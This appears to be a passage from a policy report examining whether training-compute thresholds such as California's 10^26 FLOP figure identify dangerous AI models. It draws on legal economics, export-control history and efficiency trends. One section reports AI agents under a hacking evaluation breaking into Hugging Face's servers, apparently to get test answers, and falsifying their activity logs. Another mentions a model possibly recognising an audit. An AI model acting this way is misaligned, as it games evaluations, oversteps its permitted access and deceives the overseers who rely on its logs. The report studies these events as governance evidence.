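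The age limit is easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and leaves some dangerous ones of 58 in the cockpit. The ban on unreasonable risk matches the purpose of the law almost word for word, but airlines, doctors and judges would disagree about what it meant, so they would make mistakes too. Diver called the age limit's mistakes errors of misspecification and the vague ban's mistakes errors of misapplication. The tables might avoid most mistakes of both kinds, but they would be hard to use.

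Like the age limit, a compute threshold is a single number that anyone can check and that has some connection to the danger. Aviation regulators could have drawn up the tables if they had been willing to tolerate them, but AI regulators cannot do so yet because nobody knows which measurements the tables should contain.

Diver thought crude rules work best where officials have a great many cases to decide, as tax inspectors do, or where people can easily hide violations. He expected sensible policymakers to prefer flexible or intricate rules where a wrong classification has very serious consequences. Frontier AI involves few cases, and mistakes could be enormous, so on these grounds it looks like a poor candidate for a crude rule. The defence of thresholds has to rest on how expensive and slow it is to get the information a better rule would need.

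### Deciding before or after the fact

The legal economist Louis Kaplow separated the amount of detail in a law from the moment at which somebody supplies it. In the terms of Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, a rule has its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or agency judges what they did. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gave the example of a law on water pollution. It can list the substances that nobody may release, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide which ones are hazardous. (In AI policy the word "standard" usually has a different meaning. A targeted standard that told developers in advance how to secure their models would be a precise rule in Kaplow's sense.)

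Drawing up the list costs more than writing the open-ended version, but it only has to be done once. Under the open-ended version, each factory has to guess how a court would rule, and courts have to decide the question case by case. The better choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. If, hypothetically, the list cost $10 million to prepare and saved $100,000 per case, it would pay for itself after 100 cases.

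Only a few frontier models appear each year, so this reasoning seems to favour an open-ended duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care. But a court decides what that duty requires only after something has gone wrong. The duty prevents harm to the extent that developers can predict the court's decision, and they cannot predict it well when engineers disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous.

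An open-ended duty has another weakness in an industry with a few large firms. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies a regulator that does not know firms' compliance costs. If the regulator observes how much care firms take before it sets the requirement, it can infer their costs. But a firm that is large relative to the market will adjust its behaviour to influence the requirement. This is Hurwicz's problem of misreporting, except that firms mislead the regulator through their actions rather than their statements. A rule fixed in advance prevents this, although the regulator also learns less about costs.

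A compute threshold is a rule in Kaplow's sense, but it is unusually easy to write because legislators can adopt it without finding out what makes a model dangerous. Kaplow's work also suggests when a threshold will stop being good enough. The benefit of precision grows with the variation in harm between the acts a law covers, and shrinks as information becomes harder to obtain. Frontier models probably vary a great deal in how dangerous they are. If so, the difficulty of obtaining information is the only obstacle to a more precise law, and that difficulty should decrease as research progresses.

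### A test for covering a group of models

A simple calculation shows how crude a rule can be and still do more good than harm. Suppose a law covers a group of n models. Let p be the share of them that are dangerous, b the expected harm that the law averts for each dangerous model it covers, and c the cost of covering one model, dangerous or not. The law averts npb of harm and costs nc, so

net gain = n(pb − c)

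The law should cover the group when p × b is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/b.

All the figures that follow are invented. Developers release 1,000 models a year, of which 6 are dangerous. Covering a model costs $5 million, and covering a dangerous one averts $200 million of expected harm. A law is therefore worth having if at least 5/200, or 2.5 percent, of the models it covers are dangerous.

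| Policy | Models covered | Dangerous models among them | Share dangerous | Net gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover every model | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | −$3,800 million |
| Compute threshold | 12 | 5 | 42% | $940 million |
| Perfect standard, ready at once | 6 | 6 | 100% | $1,170 million |
| Perfect standard, ready after three months | 6 a year, from then on | 6 a year, from then on | 100% | about $878 million |
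| Compute threshold after it has decayed | 12 | 2 | 17% | $340 million |

The "perfect standard" in the table covers all the dangerous models and no others. It imposes the same duty as the threshold, so the two differ only in which models they cover. Covering every model would be very costly because each of the 994 harmless models adds $5 million. The threshold wrongly covers seven harmless models and misses one dangerous one, but it still achieves about four-fifths of what the perfect standard would.

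Covering a harmless model wastes $5 million, while missing a dangerous one forgoes a net benefit of $195 million. Lowering the threshold to catch the sixth dangerous model would therefore be worthwhile as long as it brought in fewer than 40 additional models, including the dangerous one. With these numbers, a good threshold would look wasteful to most of the developers it covered.

If the perfect standard takes three months longer to write than the threshold, and models are released evenly through the year, the standard loses a quarter of its benefit in the first year. That leaves about $878 million, less than the threshold's $940 million. The threshold has the larger first-year benefit if the delay is longer than about ten weeks.

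That comparison favors the threshold because it stops at the end of the first year. Once the standard is in force, it gains $230 million a year more than the threshold does, which makes up for the delay about 15 months from the start. Over two years, waiting for the standard gains roughly $2,048 million, while keeping the threshold gains $1,880 million. Using the threshold for three months and then replacing it with the standard is better than either, gaining about $1,113 million in the first year alone. The example therefore supports using a crude rule only until the better one is ready.

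The threshold may also get worse with time. Suppose developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, until only 2 of the 12 covered models are dangerous. The gain falls from $940 million to $340 million. The law still passes the test easily, because 17 percent of the models it covers are dangerous, far above the 2.5 percent needed, and an official who asked only whether it did more good than harm would leave it alone. But it would be missing four of the six dangerous models, and the advantage of a perfect standard would have grown from $230 million a year to $830 million. The case for a crude rule can thus be strong when the law is passed and much weaker a few years later, even if the law still does more good than harm.

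### If the duty does not work

The most doubtful number in the test is b, because it depends on the duty averting some harm, and counting operations averts none. The $200 million could come, for example, from a duty that prevents a fifth of the $1 billion in expected harm from a dangerous model. Regulators are at least as unsure of the fraction prevented as they are of the expected harm. If they cannot write targeted standards because nobody knows which safeguards work, they can hardly be confident that the safeguards they require will work. Premise 2 therefore somewhat undermines premise 3.

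The threshold in the example can still be justified under considerable doubt of this kind. With 5 dangerous models among 12, the duty needs to avert only $12 million of harm per dangerous model to break even, or 1.2 percent of the billion. After the decay it needs to avert $30 million, or 3 percent. The less certain the duty's effects are, the larger the share of covered models that must be dangerous for the threshold to be worthwhile. Suppose regulators think there is a one in ten chance that the duty works as hoped, and that otherwise it does nothing. On average b is then $20 million, so the fresh threshold still gains $40 million a year, but the decayed one loses $20 million.

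A more precise threshold helps little if the duty attached to it makes models more dangerous. Kaplan objected to limits on pretraining loss for this kind of reason, because he expected developers to respond with a riskier kind of training. If a duty added $20 million of expected harm to each dangerous model, the crude threshold would lose $160 million a year, and a law that covered exactly the six dangerous models would still lose $150 million. Before legislators attach a strong duty to a crude threshold, they need some evidence of whether the duty would reduce or increase harm, and refining the threshold cannot provide that evidence.

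The formula leaves out the benefit of helping regulators write a better rule sooner, which a duty to report test results or incidents may do even if it averts little harm directly. Once the threshold in the example has decayed, introducing the perfect standard a month earlier is worth about $69 million, more than the $60 million the threshold costs in a year. This favours duties that produce information when regulators know least, provided somebody reads the reports and uses them.

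### Developers just below the line

The calculation so far assumes that the same 12 models stay above the threshold whatever the law requires. But a developer may change its plans to avoid the law, as firms do under many laws that exempt small businesses. Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017) cites research on French labour rules that apply from fifty employees and distort firm size, and on American companies that stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting. These exempt companies also reported less reliably than companies only moderately larger.

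The chip industry has already behaved this way under an AI rule. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. The department extended the controls to those chips a year later.

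Kaplow models how such behaviour affects a regulation's value. Firms differ in efficiency, and the regulator can observe each firm's output but not its efficiency. Only firms that produce more than a set amount must use a safer, more expensive method. The most efficient firms produce well above that amount and comply, while the least efficient would have stayed below it anyway. Firms in between produce exactly the maximum exempt amount, and some of them have cut their output sharply to do so.

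Kaplow shows that this cut in output can be a gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm would make 200 units under regulation but makes only 100 to be exempt. Each unit does $3 of harm to outsiders without the safer method and $2 with it. Shrinking then reduces the total harm from $400 to $300. If the safer method brought the harm down to $1 a unit, shrinking would instead raise the total from $200 to $300. Shrinking to avoid regulation is therefore more likely to increase harm when the regulation is more effective.

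Compliance costs cancel out of this comparison because the firm on the margin finds complying and shrinking to qualify for the exemption equally profitable. What it saves on compliance, it loses on sales, so its choice affects society only through the harm to outsiders. Compliance costs still influence which firm is on the margin, but Kaplow found that higher costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption, and that it may be best to have no exemption. A developer therefore cannot justify a higher threshold just by showing that a law is expensive to obey.

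Under a compute threshold, the equivalent of cutting output is training a smaller model. If the smaller model is much less dangerous, avoiding the threshold does some good. If the developer reaches the same capability with less counted computation, a dangerous model goes unregulated with no offsetting benefit. In the invented example, if two of the five dangerous models avoided the threshold this way, the annual gain would fall from $940 million to $550 million. Which outcome is more common depends on how closely a model's danger tracks its training compute.

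Kaplow also points out that small firms, which laws tend to exempt, are the most likely to be unable to pay for a large accident. That inability is one of the grounds for premise 1. California's revenue test exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties. This may still be right if their models are rarely dangerous, but their size alone is a poor reason to exempt them.

### When a proxy stops working

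A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what a rule is really about. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a law relies on a proxy that fails to serve the law's purpose, as happened when the threshold in the example decayed. The term comes from technical research on AI. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to drive in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, and never finished the race.

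An imperfect proxy can still be useful. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour prohibits some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but the police can enforce it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. Problems arise when circumstances change and the proxy is not updated. The American attempt to control exports of powerful computers is the closest to a compute threshold of the historical cases the institute describes.

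The US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It measured a computer's power by how many millions of operations it could in theory perform each second (MTOPS). This was a measure of speed, unlike training compute. In 1991 the government treated any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer.

Ordinary computers soon became faster than that, and foreign manufacturers were selling them. American companies then lost sales because of the controls, which did less and less to keep the machines from anyone. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, to 7,000 in 1996 and to 12,300 in 1999. Two increases in 2000 took it to 28,000, and another took it to 85,000 in January 2001. In the 2000 fiscal year the government approved 247 licences for high-performance computers and denied only five,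 though some exporters presumably never applied for sales that they expected it to refuse.

Raising the limit dealt with harmless computers that had drifted above it, but not with clustering. In the late 1990s, engineers discovered that they could link many ordinary computers into a cluster faster than most supercomputers, so a buyer could get around the limit by importing many machines below it. The 1998 report *Export Controls*, by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, noted that MTOPS did not show how a given machine would perform on a given application. GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) concluded that the whole system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop countries from clustering them.

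The government kept MTOPS as its measure and continued to raise the limit. In March 2001 GAO told Congress, in testimony also titled *Export Controls* (2001), that the president had not adequately justified the latest increase and had not addressed all the military uses of computers at the new level. The next increase, in January 2002, raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1991 limit. GAO again asked for a more thorough analysis in *Export Controls* (2002). The government did not replace MTOPS with a different measure of performance until 2006. By the institute's count, the controls had been badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

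Officials had changed the threshold seven times by 2002, but they took more than five years after GAO's verdict to change the metric. Frequent updating is usually a sign that someone is maintaining a rule, but here it may have helped to preserve a bad one, because each increase satisfied the exporters who were complaining without addressing the clusters.

A training compute threshold does not have the same loophole, because it counts the total operations across all the machines. The institute expects it to fail in another way. As computation gets cheaper, more developers will exceed the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable, and as training methods improve, others will build dangerous models below it. If both happen at once, legislators cannot fix the threshold by moving it. Raising it would exempt the unremarkable models but miss more of the dangerous ones, while lowering it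 would catch more dangerous models but also more unremarkable ones.

### Delay against lock-in

The export controls show a risk to weigh against premise 3, which is that a crude rule may delay the better one. This can happen because having a rule removes the urgency, or because people have organised their business around it. Diver observed that even when officials learn that a rule is wrong, amending it is costly and society bears losses in the meantime.

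The invented example can put a limit on how much postponement is tolerable. Let D be the number of years that the perfect standard would take if legislators simply waited for it, and T the number of years it would take if they adopted the threshold first. Waiting forgoes $1,170 million a year for D years. Adopting the threshold forgoes only the difference between the standard's annual gain and the threshold's own gain, g, but does so for T years. In millions of dollars, the threshold is the better choice as long as

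(1,170 − g) × T < 1,170 × D

T can be about five times as long as D with the fresh threshold, where g is 940, but only about 1.4 times as long with the decayed one, where g is 340. If the standard is three months away, a fresh threshold may delay it to 15 months and still be worthwhile, but a decayed one may delay it only to a little over four months. If the standard is three years away, the limits are about 15 years and a little over four years. A threshold is unlikely to stay fresh for 15 years, so the true limit in that case lies between the two.

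Premise 3 is thus strongest for standards that depend on unsolved science, because nobody knows when those will be ready, and doing nothing until then could mean years without protection. It is weak for standards that regulators could write now, such as secure storage of models, because a crude rule would have little delay to cover. Legislators can attach such requirements to a compute threshold immediately.

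There is little evidence so far on whether compute thresholds cause lock-in. New York and Illinois copied California's 10^26 threshold, but the duties attached to it have been less stable. Illinois added an independent audit requirement, and Governor Newsom ordered work on new safety regulations within nine months of SB 53 taking effect. He did so after an incident involving OpenAI's agents had exposed gaps in the law, which suggests that states may revise a crude rule when its failures are public.

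Mistakes that burden the people a law covers tend to become public quickly. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, which defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators soon noticed, and the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. Nobody complains like this when a law covers too little, so legislators who adopt a compute threshold as a temporary measure need to set a date for reviewing both the number and the choice of compute as the metric.

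## How well training compute identifies dangerous models

Premise 4 is that training compute identifies risky models well enough. It can do so only if more compute makes models more capable and more capable models are more likely to do severe harm. If both relationships are weak, compute predicts severe harm much less well than either relationship alone would suggest.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the correlation between compute and capability across models is 0.8 and the correlation between capability and danger is 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. If both relationships are roughly linear and compute affects danger only through capability, the correlation between compute and danger is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Compute then accounts for 0.48², or 23 percent, of the variation in danger. A filter this poor would miss many dangerous models, but it might still do more good than harm, since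 in the earlier invented example a law was worth having if one covered model in forty was dangerous.

### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute as a trigger. It bases the link between compute and capability on scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how a model's loss, or prediction error, falls as developers use more compute. Kaplan et al. (2020) found that loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, provided that developers divided the compute sensibly between parameters and data. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A model with lower loss can usually do more, but loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is not enough to establish whether a model has learned any particular skill.

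Heim and Koessler give two reasons why more capable models can do more harm. First, many skills can be used for both good and bad purposes. For example, a model that finds security flaws for a defender could also find them for an attacker. Second, more capable models attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage.

Their other arguments are practical. Developers can calculate training compute easily and estimate it before they begin. A company that rents out the chips can check the total without learning how its customer trained the model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers. California's legislature wanted similar properties in its definitions. The California Department of Technology, which must review them every year, says the factors it must weigh include how early and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers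 them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told the state's advisers that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk, and that compute best met these criteria.

Most of these advantages would remain even if compute were unrelated to danger. A regulator could also count a company's employees cheaply, for example, and check the number from outside. The practical advantages are a reason to prefer compute to another measure that tracks danger about equally well, but they don't justify using compute if it fails to track danger.

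Heim and Koessler call training compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks", and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter. Developers above the threshold would notify the government and test their models, and the test results would determine which safeguards they needed. Over-inclusion would then matter much less, because a harmless model could pass its tests and avoid the heavier requirements. The proposal would not reduce under-inclusion, because developers would not have to test dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

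### Smaller models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and capability is too unstable to support a threshold. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker also plotted two years of results from a public leaderboard and found that a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model below that size.

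This evidence compares parameters, and the thresholds in law count operations. The difference matters because a developer can train a small model on far more text. With the formula C = 6ND and the developers' published token counts, three of these models compare as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
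| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |

Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but its training used about a fifth of Falcon's compute and nearly twice BLOOM's. Aya, which outperformed BLOOM, may have used as much compute as BLOOM or more, since training an 8-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens would match BLOOM's total.

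The comparison with Falcon still holds after the correction. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered Falcon and exempted Llama 3 8B, the better model. No actual law produced this error, since all three models are well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and a reversal among models of this size doesn't show that reversals are common at the frontier. Hooker attributed such cases to better data and training methods, which developers of large models can also use.

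Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified relevant challenges but had misdescribed existing regulations and overlooked what a threshold is for. This is a fair reply to Hooker's conclusion that thresholds are likely to fail to mitigate risk, because a threshold serves as a filter and isn't meant to mitigate risk itself. But it doesn't answer the Falcon example, because a filter that selects the weaker of two models for testing has selected the wrong one.

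Hooker also complained that no government using a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 had justified the number. Some harms increase with model size, including toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, but researchers had already found these in models far below either threshold. Legislators were therefore relying on a prediction that new dangers would appear with more compute, and Hooker thought researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would emerge at which scale.

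### How fast a threshold decays

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months means that efficiency nearly triples each year.

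At that rate, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take C₀/3^t after t years. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start, three years of progress give

10^26 / 3^3 = 10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU's threshold as well as California's. The figure is sensitive to the rate of improvement, as the ends of Ho's range show:

| Improvement each year | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
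|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving in 14 months) | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.9 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold (halving in 5 months) | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.4 years |

American officials first adopted the figure of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. If that was ever the point at which models became dangerous, it no longer was by the end of 2026. Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could by then have used about a sixth of the compute to get the performance that required 10^26 FLOP in 2023. The estimate also comes from models released up to 2023, so it leaves out any gains from newer training methods.

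Developers have their own reasons to use less compute, which makes a threshold less effective at identifying dangerous models over time. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that compute differs from the size measures in other regulation because it is a cost. American law regulates banks differently depending on how much capital they hold, and although this distorts some decisions, banks generally still want to grow. An AI developer that can get the same result with less compute will do so even without regulation, and a threshold adds to that incentive.

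The law probably adds little to this incentive when the duties are light. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $100 million and a new method halves the compute. The developer saves $50 million with or without a law. If the method also takes the model below the threshold and saves $5 million in compliance costs, the law has increased the reward by a tenth. Heim and Koessler are therefore right that efficiency improvements are mostly ordinary progress and not deliberate evasion, but either way the threshold no longer brings the model to the regulator's attention.

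Ball's contrast with banks is also stronger for a single level of capability than for a company's whole budget. A developer that learns to train last year's model for half the price may spend the savings on a better one. Heim and Koessler say training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, while methods were also improving rapidly. Ball accepted that the leading developers aim for massive scale, and he would have kept reporting requirements for the models trained with the most compute. He disagrees with Heim and Koessler mostly about using compute for anything beyond such reporting.

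### Reinforcement learning

Hooker and Ball were writing before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind examined how much capability this kind of training adds, and how little compute it had taken:

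| Model before and after | Test | Score before | Score after | Added training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1-high | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48% | 77% | Probably under 10% of pretraining |
| GPT-4o and o1-high | MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 50% | 95% | Probably under 10% of pretraining |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero, start and end of reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 10% | 71% | About 20% of pretraining |

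According to Epoch AI, the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had spent the same additional compute on more pretraining. A threshold based on total operations counts both uses equally. If a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP received a further 10 percent of reinforcement learning, its total would reach only 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. It would stay below California's threshold even though its abilities had changed greatly.

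The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is less controlled than the one for R1-Zero. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and Epoch AI's compute figures are guesses. The high setting also lets o1 use more computation when answering, which accounts for part of the gain. All three tests cover subjects where answers are easy to check automatically, which is where reinforcement learning works best, so the ability to help with a biological weapon would not necessarily show a similar jump.

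Reinforcement learning also undermines Heim and Koessler's recommendation to simplify the count by including only pretraining compute. They argued that the compute used afterwards was usually about 1 percent of pretraining compute, and at most about 14 percent in the large models that they knew of. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Leaving out the later compute would therefore probably change the count very little, even if that compute greatly improved the model.

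Reasoning training's share of compute also seemed unlikely to stay small. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Starting from 10 percent of pretraining compute, reasoning training would catch up in roughly four to seven months. That growth has to slow once the share is large, because sustaining it becomes expensive for developers. Until then, a regulator who relies on a scaling law for pretraining would be using a relationship that describes less and less of what developers do.

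### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of its teacher's training compute. Distillation has since become common among frontier developers, and Meta used it to train the smaller models in its Llama 4 family. Developers also train models on text written by other models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model than Microsoft's phi-4, generated such text for phi-4, using compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget.

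California's count includes the compute used for a model's original training run and any later changes to the model. On a plain reading, it excludes the compute used to train a separate teacher model. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and distils it into a student with 3 × 10^25. The student is below the threshold, though much of its ability comes from a teacher that is above it. The company remains a frontier developer under SB 53 because it trained the teacher. If a different company trained the student on the teacher's outputs, neither the student nor its developer would be covered.

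Distillation has limits as a way around a compute threshold. A student model can learn a great deal from its teacher with little compute, but someone has to train the teacher first, and such a student will usually be somewhat less capable. A law that covers teachers therefore gives regulators a chance to learn about a dangerous capability before it spreads. This helps only if they find out soon enough to act and the teacher's developer tests for that capability.

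### From capability to harm

The damage a model can do also depends on how people use it. A user can let it think for longer, give it tools such as a web browser, or run many copies of it, all without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, which Anthropic made by giving a Claude model programming tools, and to OpenAI's o3, which performed much better with tools than without.

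The computation needed to run many copies is tiny compared with the thresholds. Generating one token takes about two operations for each active parameter. If a model has 100 billion active parameters and a thousand copies of it each produce a million tokens, the total is

2 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

or two millionths of 10^26. (This ignores the cost of reading long inputs, which can be considerable.) Repetition can matter a great deal for a task where failure is cheap and success is obvious. A model that succeeds once in a hundred independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300. An attack on a computer network may allow many attempts of this sort, while work with a pathogen mostly doesn't.

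A model's danger also depends on access and safeguards. Anyone can download a model with open weights and remove its safeguards by further training, so it may be more dangerous than a more capable model that its developer monitors. The type of training data matters too. President Biden's executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which shows that its drafters expected the danger from a given amount of compute to vary by field.

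More training compute could make some kinds of harm less likely. In Anthropic's 2026 audit of four Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, although the strongest may simply have recognised the test. If the result is real, more compute makes a model more capable but less inclined to misbehave in some ways unprompted. That would weaken the link between compute and accidents but not between compute and misuse, because a malicious user can still deceive a well-behaved model into helping.

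### Claude models below the line

The most direct evidence about the 10^26 threshold is Sam McCandlish's disclosure in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models fell below it. This is a more serious problem for the threshold than Hooker's examples, because some of those Claude models had advanced the frontier, and legislators had frontier models in mind.

The calculation of algorithmic efficiency would also predict roughly this. If, for illustration, one of these models took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, three years of threefold annual improvement would make it equivalent to a model trained with about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP using the methods of 2023, over thirteen times the threshold that officials adopted that year. Outsiders may have overestimated the compute because they expected spending on training runs to keep growing. Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and two more years of fourfold annual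 growth would have brought the largest runs to about 6 × 10^26.

McCandlish did not explain how Anthropic had counted training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such counts, including what to leave out. If Anthropic distilled some of its models from a larger one, or trained them on text generated by a larger one, counting only each model's own training would give a much lower figure than counting everything that contributed to it. The disclosure also omits which models were the exceptions and how much compute Anthropic used for models it had not released. Anthropic had an interest in making the disclosure, since it supports the company's proposal to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. This is a reason to want the underlying figures, though it doesn't imply that the statement is false.

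Anthropic would still fall under SB 53 if it had one model above the threshold, so the disclosure matters more for duties that apply to particular models. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains that developers must publish a transparency report before deployment. This duty applies to frontier models, which the law defines by compute, so a covered company could apparently release a model trained with less than 10^26 operations without publishing a report. Anthropic has published risk reports anyway, but the law was meant to make such transparency compulsory.

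California's definition of "frontier model" may therefore fail the state's own criterion. The Department of Technology has to recommend updates so that the term applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", but the present definition excludes any model that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to get the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of them found a message board that the agents were using, and about 700 joined the attack. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. The two organisations found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, but had agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards were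 effective. California's emergency services office did not require a report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, an official there, told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

Snow was talking about the threshold for reporting an incident, so this does not prove that the compute threshold was too high. The compute threshold is one of two parts of the law that could have excluded the incident. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, the bill was amended to exclude models below that threshold. OpenAI's status as a frontier developer is therefore not enough for the law to cover the incident, because the model involved must also have been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

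The other is the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm. They cover death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Nobody reported deaths or injuries at Hugging Face, or damage near $1 billion, so these three categories would have excluded the incident however much compute OpenAI had used.

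The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. The falsified logs arguably fit this category, especially as OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception. State officials may have thought the increase in catastrophic risk was too small, or that the exclusion for evaluations applied. They may also have thought the model was below the compute threshold, though none of their reported statements suggest this.

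Their other remarks suggest that the obstacle was the definition of harm. A spokesperson for the emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In November the Governor of California published recommendations that included expanding incident reporting. State Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the hack. That bill had the same compute threshold of 10^26, so if he is right, the threshold was not what kept the hack outside SB 53.

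The definition of harm was therefore enough to exclude the incident from three of the four categories, and it is the most likely reason the fourth did not apply. The public statements do not establish whether the compute threshold would also have excluded it. The reporting duty was clearly too narrow in this case, but the compute threshold was under-inclusive only if the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude is a reason not to assume that a frontier OpenAI model had used more.

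The attack is better evidence about the link from capability to harm. Hundreds of copies of a model acted together on tasks that took them outside OpenAI's systems. The number of copies and what they could reach resulted from decisions OpenAI made after training. A regulator counting training operations would have learned that OpenAI might have a powerful model, but not that it was about to run such a test.

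### Whether the most capable models still use the most compute

A defender of thresholds can accept all of this and still argue that the most capable models at any moment tend to be among those trained with the most compute. Better methods help large developers as well as small ones, so if everyone's methods improve threefold, a developer with ten times as much compute as its rival keeps its tenfold lead.

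If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need methods about two years ahead of the rival's to match it. That is a long lead in an industry where researchers publish, change employers and study one another's products. A developer with a third of the compute would need a lead of only one year. Compute should therefore distinguish frontier models from the rest fairly well, but it should be a poor guide to how the models near the top rank against each other.

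The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this reply but too limited to confirm it, because developers mostly keep their training compute private. Of the four Claude models in Anthropic's audit, Fable 5.2 had the strongest pretraining. OpenAI found that its models could complete more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining loss fell. These observations support a connection between pretraining and capability, but they do not isolate the effect of compute, since better data and methods also reduce loss.

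McCandlish's disclosure could support or weaken the reply, depending on how much compute Anthropic's competitors used. David Sacks had said the leading models used about 10^27 FLOP. If the competitors did use that much, some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute, and ranking models by compute failed badly. If they also used close to 10^26 FLOP or less, the ranking may still hold, and only the threshold in the law may be wrong. Figures from OpenAI and Google would settle the question, and a regulator could demand them in confidence.

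Even if the best models still rank near the top by training compute, that does not justify a fixed threshold. The state laws cover models above a particular amount of compute, and all the models at the top of the ranking could be below it. A defender would have to change the threshold as the ranking changed, or add another trigger such as a test of capabilities.

Epoch AI is sceptical of the present metrics but still expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing "at the top of compute spend". This is more plausible for companies than for individual models. A company with a great deal of compute can train a large teacher model, generate data with it, run thousands of experiments and then release a small model that benefits from all of this work. The small model's own training compute may be modest even though the company's total is large. Compute is therefore a better guide to which companies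 are likely to produce dangerous models than to which of their models are dangerous.

SB 53 makes some use of this by placing duties on the developer as well as on particular models. The approach fails for a company that never trains a large model of its own. Such a company might train on the outputs of other companies' models and reach a dangerous capability a year or two after frontier developers did, using a fraction of 10^26 operations. Neither its largest model nor its total compute would draw a regulator's attention.

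## Setting, measuring and updating the threshold

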